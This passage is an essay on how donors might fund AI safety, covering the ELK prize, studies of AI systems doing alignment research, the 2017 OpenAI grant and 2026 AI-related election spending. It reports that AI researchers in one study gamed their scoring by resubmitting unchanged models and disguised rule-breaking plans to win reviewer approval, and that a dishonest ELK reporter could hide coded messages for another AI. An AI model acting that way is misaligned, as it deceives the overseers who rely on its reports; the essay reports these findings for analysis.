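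Sam Marks, for example, proposed a rule that the reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. A thief might commit a series of robberies, covering the camera with a fake picture a little faster each time, until the camera no longer catches him. An honest reporter answers each time that the diamond is gone. A reporter that imitates human beliefs changes its answer at the first robbery the camera misses, and the rule would penalise that jump. ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" is a small change to the sentence that reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter's answer would also jump.

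The most popular approach was to reward the reporter if a second AI found its answers useful. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could hide coded information for the second AI in its answers, for instance by making up claims about things no human can check, such as events on the far side of the moon.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. This suggests that funding a few hundred more entries would have produced the same ideas again.

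The contest may have been more useful for finding people. Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that it existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. He won a prize himself, despite having almost no formal technical training. ARC could learn a lot about how someone thinks from a serious attempt, even a failed one, and it might never have interviewed some of the entrants otherwise.

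ARC could only run such a contest because its researchers had invented the problem and knew how to attack a proposed solution. Even so, ARC said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct its mistakes. A donor with the same $274,000 but no such judges would not have known which of the 197 proposals to reward. Even a proposal that survived ARC's counterexamples could still be wrong, because there might be others that nobody had found yet.

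A much larger prize would take up more of the judges' time. If ARC had offered a hundred times as much money and received a hundred times as many proposals, spending two hours on each would have taken about 39,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person, and ARC had only two researchers at the time. Prizes avoid this problem when the result is checkable. A donor who offers $1 million for a proof that a computer can verify doesn't need to understand the proof, and she can reject ten thousand wrong answers with very little effort. For research without an agreed test, she needs the same rare judgement to award a prize as to make a grant, though she can wait to judge until the work is finished.

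### Research by AI systems

Donors can now buy some research without recruiting anyone, by paying for AI systems to do it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) tested this on ten faults that researchers can already measure, such as deceiving users, flattering them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three were affiliated with Anthropic, whose Claude models did the research.

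For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They could see one another's results and build on them. A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks and gave it zero unless it improved all of them. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

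For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in most cases, to simulated conversations of one to five turns in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. Success depended on several good benchmarks, because methods optimised for only one didn't work reliably elsewhere.

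Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But the AI researchers were much cheaper. Each cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human. Running all five for a full 48 hours would cost at most $960, excluding the cost of chips, while eight hours of one human's time cost $1,200.

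In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test of the same ten faults, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. This result is the most relevant to frontier AI because it involved a powerful model, but it covered only faults that Anthropic already knew how to test for.

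Chen and colleagues caught the AIs doing the research cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a better score by chance. In a few cases, an AI disguised a plan that broke the rules so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. The reviewer and the monitor were AI models too, so they may have missed some cheating, and an AI that tried harder to cheat would be harder to catch.

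AI did much worse at research without a fixed score. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude had six days, $3,000 for model fees and separate money for chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

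They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computers and running hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas were similar to the authors' own. But it dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In one case it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of designing a better study.

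More money would have made no difference to either run, since both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the AI could see its remaining budget and had instructions to use it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the whole sum in just over two days and still produced a weak paper with many of the same faults.

Two papers are very little evidence. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. They plan to test newer models, and the result may not hold for long. But the failures were clear, and they came where a researcher has to decide what is worth doing.

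### What AI makes cheaper

The two studies suggest that AI has made research much cheaper when an agreed test can check the results, and has also made known products such as software and routine experiments much cheaper. There is little sign yet that AI has made research without such a test much cheaper. Suppose a $10 million project spends $4 million on experiments and $6 million on people who decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. If AI cuts the cost of the experiments by 90%, the project still costs $6.4 million.

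Judgement would also be easier to buy if an AI could reliably tell good research from bad, and Wentworth's problem would largely disappear. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study identified many of the flaws that human experts later criticised. The AI's own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts. To find out whether such tools would help a funder, someone would have to give them a mixture of good and bad papers and see whether they can tell them apart. The experiment would be fairly cheap and its results checkable.

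Until such judges exist, buying large amounts of AI research could leave a donor worse off. Bowkis and colleagues point out that companies train AI systems to produce work people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. So if a donor pays for a thousand AI-written studies, more than she can read, and they all conclude that a system is safe, she may have much less evidence than she thinks.

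Economic models can make this problem easy to miss. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario. Gan assumes that this computing power produces knowledge that lowers the danger. The experiments by Chen and colleagues give that assumption some support for checkable research. Gan also notes that an outsider can't easily tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, so a donor who pays for computing time may not know which she has bought.

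As checkable research gets cheaper, good tests become more valuable. AI systems doing research have nothing to work towards if nobody has thought to measure a fault, and some of the most dangerous faults may first appear in models more capable than today's. A donor could pay people to build tests for these faults, and each good test would turn part of a vague problem into one that AI can work on for a few dollars an hour. She would still need someone who can tell whether a test measures the danger or only something that resembles it. AI companies will probably pay for much of the cheap research, as Anthropic has begun to do, so her money is likely to make more difference if spent on tests.

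## Donations that raise the risk or meet opposing money

A company can use a good score on a safety test to justify releasing a model whose worst faults the test doesn't cover. The donor who paid for the test would then have made a catastrophe more likely. Grantmakers use the term "sign uncertainty" when they don't know whether achieving a goal would lower the risk or raise it. This is worse than doubting that a project will work, because a project that fails only wastes the donor's money.

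To allow for harm, the basic calculation needs another term:

*reduction in risk = (chance that the donation makes the project happen) × [(chance that it helps) × (fall in risk) − (chance that it harms) × (rise in risk)]*

Suppose a $10 million project that nobody else would fund has a 10% chance of lowering existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. On average, it lowers the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). If it also has a 3% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the average reduction falls to 0.7 basis points, and the cost per basis point rises from $10 million to about $14 million. If the chance of raising the risk is 10%, the average reduction is zero, and above 10% the donation increases the risk on average.

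The possible harm can also be larger than the possible benefit. If the project might raise the risk by 0.3 percentage points, a 3% chance of that cancels nine tenths of the expected benefit, so reducing the risk by one basis point costs $100 million. Donors will probably underestimate the expected harm, because applicants describe at length how their projects could help and have little reason to explain how they could backfire. A bigger budget doesn't solve this, because it multiplies the harm along with the benefit.

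Muehlhauser explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that uncertainty about whether a change would do good or harm limited what Open Philanthropy would fund. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might hand the lead in AI to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might speed up economic growth and make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to prepare. His team had no settled list of goals it was confident would help, so it favoured research into which goals were good, training and career support, advice to governments, and a few aims it had come to believe in, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are reliable.

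In a footnote, Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing almost nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. The grant produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If it instead has a 25% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average drops to 10 units, and each costs $100,000.

That grant is still good on average, but he adds in another footnote that a funder may have to reject it. Open Philanthropy traditionally wanted roughly $100 of benefit for every dollar it gave. A grant worth $160 per dollar meets that standard, but not if the possibility of harm cuts its expected value to a quarter, or $40 per dollar.

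Muehlhauser's model of a great success is a policy that much more clearly reduced risk. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded work on what would happen to its nuclear weapons. The resulting report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that paid for dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. People could argue about the programme's cost, but few thought that leaving warheads unguarded would make the world safer. AI donors have fewer goals with such clear benefits, and specialists disagree about many of the goals they do have.

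### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, to be paid over three years. It said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky, by then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy was worried about the danger from very powerful AI, and it wanted to be close enough to influence how OpenAI built it if OpenAI was going to be among the first to do so. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI, and that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano.

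In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several colleagues founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and competitors hurried to release their own products. A year later Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

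People who think the grant helped start a race can point to its timing and size. It came before any large investor had arrived, and it supplied nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI's nonprofit received, which total about $130 million by the company's own count. An endorsement from a funder known for worrying about AI may also have helped OpenAI recruit people who shared that worry. According to Forbes India, neither the couple behind the money nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, so they have no share of the resulting fortune to spend on safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now spends some of that fortune on campaigns against regulation.

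The grant may also have changed very little. OpenAI had rich backers who could have covered the $30 million, and it soon raised more than 30 times as much from Microsoft. Google had more money and more researchers, and it published the design behind today's language models in the year of the grant. On this view, the grant brought ChatGPT forward by a few months at most, and what matters is how donors would have used those months.

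Outsiders don't know what Karnofsky persuaded OpenAI to do or not to do, so the board seat's influence is harder to judge. He had four years to advise on the organisation's rules while it was young and probably most open to advice. In 2023 the directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but couldn't keep him out when employees and investors objected. This is evidence that a board seat's influence has limits. The seat could still have been valuable in 2017, when OpenAI had no outside investors to please.

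The formula shows how people who agree on this history can still disagree about the grant. Someone might give the board seat a 5% chance of having lowered existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, and the money a 1% chance of having raised it by 1 percentage point. These effects cancel. If she lowered the second probability to 0.5%, the grant would on balance have reduced the risk by half a basis point for $30 million, a lower price than most in Zhang's discussion. At 2%, it would have raised the risk by one basis point. Events since 2017 don't settle which of these two probabilities is right.

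Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic has led to a related argument. He took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. The magazine reported that he and Tuna had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, so that any large return would go to philanthropy and nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. If the stake has since risen as much as the co-founders' holdings, it is worth almost $3 billion.

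An investor in a successful company can get back far more than she put in and donate it, which a grantmaker can't. Anthropic's supporters also argue that a safety-minded company at the front of the field can set standards for the others. Its critics reply that one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Both can be true, so the overall change in risk depends on which effect is larger. Even $3 billion in returns donated to safety wouldn't justify an investment that raised the risk by more than the money can reduce it.

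### Safety work that brings danger closer

A donor who never gives to an AI company can still speed up AI by funding safety research that makes models more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, as a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for millions of people to want it. Methods for controlling untrustworthy models could have a similar effect by letting companies use such models sooner.

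Whether this makes the research harmful depends on how useful the lost time would have been. Suppose a technique lowers existential risk by 10 basis points but brings dangerous AI three months closer. If researchers and governments would have lowered the risk by 2 basis points in each of those months, the technique still reduces it by 4 overall. If they would have lowered it by 5 a month, the technique raises it by 5 overall.

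The researchers have two good replies. The first is that companies badly want their models to follow instructions and would soon have found such methods themselves, so the safety researchers sped up their discovery by less than it seems. The second is that companies readily adopt a safety technique that also improves the product but may ignore one that only costs money. But the first reply also weakens the case for donating, because it means the donor bought only a few months' head start. She is less likely to hasten AI if she funds work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as outside investigations.

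Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, describe another way for safety work to backfire. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. With it she will climb higher and fall further, so it is kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

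1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

If AI's power doubles every year and the damage is proportional to its power, a first failure after three years does 8 units of damage. A safety measure that delays the failure until after six years raises the damage to 64. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle in which reasonable premises lead to a conclusion hardly anyone accepts, and ask which premise to give up. They don't apply the argument to safety in general; an aircraft maintenance checklist, for example, doesn't make the aircraft more dangerous over time.

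The first premise looks the weakest, because an AI disaster is certain to happen eventually only if the yearly chance of one doesn't fall fast enough. If that chance stays at 5%, a disaster is almost certain eventually, and the chance of one within 50 years is 92%. But if the chance starts at 5% and safety research halves it each year, the total chance of a disaster stays just under 10%, however long one waits.

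Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can eliminate the risk. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and physical devices, which limit its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires a precision that destruction doesn't. And if people use more powerful AI to improve the safeguards, the same power increases the possible harm, so even a brief lapse in safety could lead to disaster. These are serious reasons to expect that some risk will always remain. A remaining risk of 0.1% a year would still make failure certain eventually, but the average wait would be a thousand years, and most people would accept those terms.

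One might instead reject the second premise by limiting the damage an AI system can do when it misbehaves, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think such measures face the same obstacles, because the net has to hold after longer and longer falls as AI becomes more powerful. They also note that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. Once AI could kill everyone, delaying the failure no longer makes it worse and gives people more time alive.

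Small failures can teach people to prevent large ones. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and changed its safety practices. If a superficial patch had stopped that attack, the company might have learnt the same lesson from a worse one. But people learnt as much as they did partly because METR and Redwood had trained investigators who could examine the transcripts. This gives donors reason to be wary of work that only hides the symptoms of a fault, and to favour work that finds the causes and gets them published. The argument gives no reason against trying to persuade AI developers to pull back.

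### Greaves on cluelessness

These arguments leave a donor with plausible reasons on both sides and no accepted way to weigh them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves analysed this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). She begins with a simpler case. If you help someone across the road, you slightly change the timing of her day and many other people's, which may affect which children people conceive and who lives centuries from now. One of those people might be a tyrant, but not helping might also lead to a tyrant's birth. You have no reason to think either more likely, so you can ignore both possibilities and help.

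In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, the reasons to expect good effects differ from the reasons to expect bad ones, and we can't assume that they balance. For example, saving children's lives with mosquito nets may change how many children parents have, and so the size of the population. There are serious arguments that this is good and serious arguments that it is bad, and they rest on different evidence. Greaves suggests that a reasonable person may then have only a range of probabilities for the outcome, rather than a single one.

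Giving to OpenAI in 2017 fits this description well, since a funder had some reasons to expect influence and others to expect a race. Suppose the donor to the earlier $10 million project, which has a 10% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points, can only put the chance of equal harm somewhere between 3% and 17%. The expected net effect could then be anything from 0.7 basis points of benefit to 0.7 of harm. She might use the midpoint, 10%, and conclude that the project is worth nothing. But if she keeps the whole range, she can't tell whether the project would help or harm on balance, and making it slightly better wouldn't change that.

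Donors can judge some AI grants even when they are unsure how likely the grants are to do harm. If the chance of harm is between 2% and 6%, the project helps on average anywhere in that range, so the donor can fund it without knowing the exact figure. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring system is probably such a case. Fixing holes in a system that monitors AI agents could do harm, for example by making OpenAI overconfident, but the reasons to expect benefit seem much stronger. Funding a campaign to stop AI development in one country is harder to judge, because there are detailed arguments for both large benefits and large harms.

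Buying bed nets doesn't avoid this problem either, since Greaves's own example is about nets. A donor can limit the problem there by deciding to care only about people now alive, because the dispute over nets is mostly about later generations. That works less well for AI, because whether a grant in 2017 brought dangerous systems closer matters to people alive today.

### Spending that provokes spending

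Political donors have opponents who can respond. For example, a campaign for stricter AI laws may cause its opponents to raise more money. Researchers who study AI control don't have this problem, because no rival group is paid to undo their experiments.

A simple model gives each side influence equal to its share of the total spending. If each side spends $50 million, each has 50% of the influence. If donors to one side add $10 million and the opponents don't respond, that side's share rises to about 55%. If the opponents match the $10 million, the share returns to 50%, and the two sides have spent another $20 million without changing their relative influence. If the opponents are angry enough to add $15 million, the share falls to 48%. A donor estimating the effect of her donation therefore has to predict how opponents will respond, as well as the effect of the advertisements she funds.

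The 2026 elections for the US Congress were the first large contest of this kind over AI. Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the two main networks. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are among its other largest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it.

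Each side can claim to be responding to the other. In Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, argues that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. By 30 June, the nonprofit behind Public First said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against the other side's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

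Anthropic gave that nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. With the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence the election of any candidate. The press had described the first gift differently, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The restriction may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the educational work, the nonprofit can ask its other donors for election money. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million to Public First separately, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

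Staff of the AI companies also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main donor.) Campaigns prefer direct gifts because they decide how to spend them, and voters resent them less. But the total can't grow much, because one person may give a candidate at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections together. Someone with $10 million to spend has to use other channels. The $186,000 that Anthropic staff gave to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, must have come from at least 27 people.

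Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI, and his campaign for Congress drew more AI money than any other race. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Rogelberg reports that groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million supporting him, about $15 million of it from Public First, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favourite, had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. If both AI groups' sides had stayed out of the race, Lasher would probably still have won with the same policy, and their donors would have kept $27 million.

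The attack on Bores also hurt the attackers. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the attack mobilised safety advocates, and that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested.

### The November results

The groups' own totals are higher than those in federal filings. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the elections, and NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending at at least $54 million. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found only $79 million in federal filings for all AI groups combined, probably because the groups also count state races and other costs. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives the results of the main November contests. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) provides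 the figures for the March primary in which Valerie Foushee defended her North Carolina seat.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $19 million for Alex Bores, $8 million against | Bores lost | Rogelberg |
| North Carolina, Foushee's Democratic primary | $1.6 million from Public First for Foushee | She led by just over 1,000 votes and went on to win | Axios |
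| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million, mostly from Leading the Future's allies, for Darline Graham | Graham lost | White |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel | White |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, then $612,000 from another group against her | Buckhout lost in November | White |
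| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November | White |

Overall, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won (59%), as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85%), with two of the latter's races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported. Leading the Future mostly backed people who were going to win anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective. A group that backs the favourite in every safe seat can have an excellent record without influencing any of the results. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how misleading win rates can be with the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

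AI money is more likely to have decided Foushee's primary than any other race. The margin was about a thousand votes, so $1.6 million of advertising could easily have changed the result, though so could many other things. She now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so this may have been Public First's most valuable spending.

Graham's defeat shows that several million dollars can't always save a candidate, even in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. It doesn't show that voters were punishing Graham for the AI industry's support, because Democrats gained across the country that night. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to the rising cost of living, the war in Iran, and the tendency of a president's party to lose such elections. AI was also unpopular, and two thirds of voters in an exit poll thought it would do more harm than good. One election can't separate the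 effects of these factors.

Neither network seriously tested how much its money could influence the November elections. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, also report that both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. Leading the Future had $31.5 million in hand in the middle of the year, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and ended with just over $20 million. An extra donation to it would probably have gone unspent.

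Some of the money's effect may be on politicians outside the races where it was spent. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians, who now know that if they lead on AI regulation, one side will attack them and the other will help. If the attack on Bores led ten other legislators to drop a bill, Leading the Future's money was well spent, even though the primary's winner supports regulation. Nobody has counted how many bills legislators dropped or decided not to write for this reason.

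How the new members of Congress vote will not by itself show what the donations achieved, because the groups chose whom to support. Rutinel and Scott Wiener of California, who both won with Public First's help, had championed state AI laws before they ran for Congress, so their votes for regulation will be no evidence that the money worked. Leading the Future's candidates are more informative, since many had little record on AI. The early signs are poor for its donors. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI regulation that its funders oppose.

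Leading the Future may still get what it wants, because it is easier to stop a law than to pass one. A federal AI bill has to pass the House and usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can then veto it. Public First's donors need to win at every stage, so a single loss is enough to stop a bill. If Congress doesn't pass the Frontier Act before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

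## Whether understanding must come before large spending

Donors to the two AI networks in the 2026 elections first had to decide whether regulating AI would make people safer, and then whether their money could win votes. Specialists still disagree about the first question. One response is that donors should pay for a better understanding of the problem before they spend heavily on solving it. If that is right, most of the new AI money should remain unspent for now.

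### Crucial considerations and strategic clarity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an idea or fact a "crucial consideration" if taking it into account would overturn a plan rather than just adjust it. In a 2014 talk he gave the example of a hiker who is using a map and compass to refine her direction when she notices that the compass needle has come loose. It could have been pointing anywhere, so her reasoning about direction was worthless. For an AI donor, a crucial consideration might be that a safety technique mainly helps companies release dangerous models sooner. A donor who missed this could spend years finding the best group to develop the technique.

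In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom recommended work that looks good under many different assumptions, particularly strategic analysis and capacity building. Strategic analysis is the search for crucial considerations. Capacity building means gathering capable people and money that can move to new priorities as the analysis uncovers them. He also wanted more technical research on AI safety, so he wasn't asking anyone to wait for a complete strategy.

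Luke Muehlhauser met the same problem as a grantmaker. His 2020 post for Open Philanthropy explained that it often couldn't tell whether a goal would do good or harm. In a follow-up, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he explained why Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to spend money on AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that shape AI) as fast as it wanted. He described three bottlenecks:

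- Very few people shared the funder's aim of improving the very long-term future. He guessed that there were a few thousand in the world, and far fewer with the skills for AI policy.
- Nobody knew which "intermediate goals" were worth pursuing. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single project. Slowing AI development is one example, and requiring outside audits is another.
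- It was hard to define research projects that would identify the good goals and that people without the funder's long-term outlook could carry out.

Muehlhauser used "strategic clarity" to mean knowing which intermediate goals would help, with enough confidence to put large resources behind them. If Open Philanthropy had had this clarity, it could have paid anyone who pursued those goals well, whatever their motives. Because it didn't, it needed people who shared its outlook and could work out the goals for themselves, and there were hardly any of them.

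He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with others who had worked in the field for years. They agreed on very little, including whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had been in the field long enough to form views. He thought a funder could act without everyone agreeing, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the answers really were unclear.

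### The argument in four premises

The case for understanding first depends on four claims:

1. What a donation achieves depends on the intermediate goal it serves.
2. For most of these goals, nobody knows how large the effect on risk would be, or whether it would be good or bad.
3. Research can reduce this ignorance cheaply and in time.
4. Money that donors hold back now will be just as useful later.

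If all four premises are true, donors should fund research into goals and hold back most of their remaining money. The argument fails if any one premise is badly wrong. For example, if donors can't learn from research which goals are good, they gain nothing by waiting for it.

Capacity building is a partial exception to the claim that everything depends on the goal. Someone who has learnt how AI policy works can help write a strict law or argue against one, so a donor can pay for her training without knowing which will be needed. Open Philanthropy mostly gave in this way at first. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it gave grantees a lot of freedom, and they see it as a strength that many grantees disagreed with one another about the dangers and the remedies. In his 2026 letter, Berger warns against funders who believe they have all the answers and treat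 grantees almost like subcontractors.

This flexibility has limits, because people apply their training to particular work. If most of a programme's graduates join AI companies, its donors have supported the work those graduates do there, even if the donors never chose that as a goal.

### Goals that many specialists support

Donors may also know more about the goals than the argument assumes. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for several practices, including risk assessments before a model's release, tests for dangerous abilities and audits by outsiders. A practice that people with such different interests support is less likely to be harmful, though it may still do little good.

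The experts said what AI companies should do, but a donor also needs to know whether her money would make the companies do it and whether that would reduce existential risk. People who agree on audits in general may disagree about a particular law, such as one that lets a regulator block the release of a model that fails its audit. Much of the disagreement about goals can therefore return when somebody has to write the rules.

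Muehlhauser's own position changed after 2021. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that much had changed, and listed 12 policies that he tentatively thought would lower existential risk from AI. They included licences to develop the most advanced models, independent testing, tracking of the best AI chips, mandatory reports of some AI incidents, and ways to shut down large computing centres quickly in an emergency. He warned that none of the 12 had received enough scrutiny, that many experts opposed each one, and that they could do more harm than good. He was writing for himself rather than his employer, and disclosed that he was an unpaid Anthropic board member.

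Within two years, Muehlhauser, a leading sceptic about intermediate goals, had gone from having no list of policies to having a list of 12. He didn't claim to be sure of any of them, but he thought he had some reason to believe each was more likely to help than to hurt. A donor who wants to do good on average needs a reason like that, though she doesn't need to be certain.

He thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period than to slow it immediately, and he did not similarly endorse slowing it by any means available. A donor who can't decide whether AI should go slower today might therefore still support efforts to track AI chips, so that governments could slow it later.

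### What research on strategy has achieved

Research on strategy is cheap. Twenty researchers at $300,000 a year each would cost $6 million, well under 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. They would be worth the money if they helped donors choose even slightly better goals. But a donor can pay for this research and spend on other things at the same time. It makes sense for her to hold back the rest of her money only if she expects the research to change her plans soon.

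In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser wrote that he and several others had tried for years to clarify which goals to pursue, but that it wasn't clear they had made much progress. He found some research informative, such as studies of the companies that make advanced chips and forecasts of when transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) might arrive. But he learned more from it about the situation than about what to do.

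One reader replied that hardly anyone seemed to have attempted such research, and that he had identified useful goals fairly easily himself. He suggested making sure the people in charge of AI policy are well equipped to decide when it matters. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work privately, but had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already share their conclusions. Specialists disagreed even about whether to make governments better informed about AI, though some of the objectors thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

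Like much alignment research, strategy research has no agreed test, so donors struggle to judge it. For example, analysts can argue equally well that faster AI progress in democracies would reduce risk or that it would increase it.

Open Philanthropy took a different approach by commissioning Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, the researchers contacted 229 people they believed knew the field well, and 107 responded. The researchers asked how people would feel about funding for 53 intermediate goals, and what overall plan might bring humanity safely through the development of transformative AI. They also asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive.

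A survey like this can show a funder which goals have broad support and which divide the field, and it can suggest goals the funder hasn't considered. But the majority may be wrong, and the 122 people who didn't respond may have held different views.

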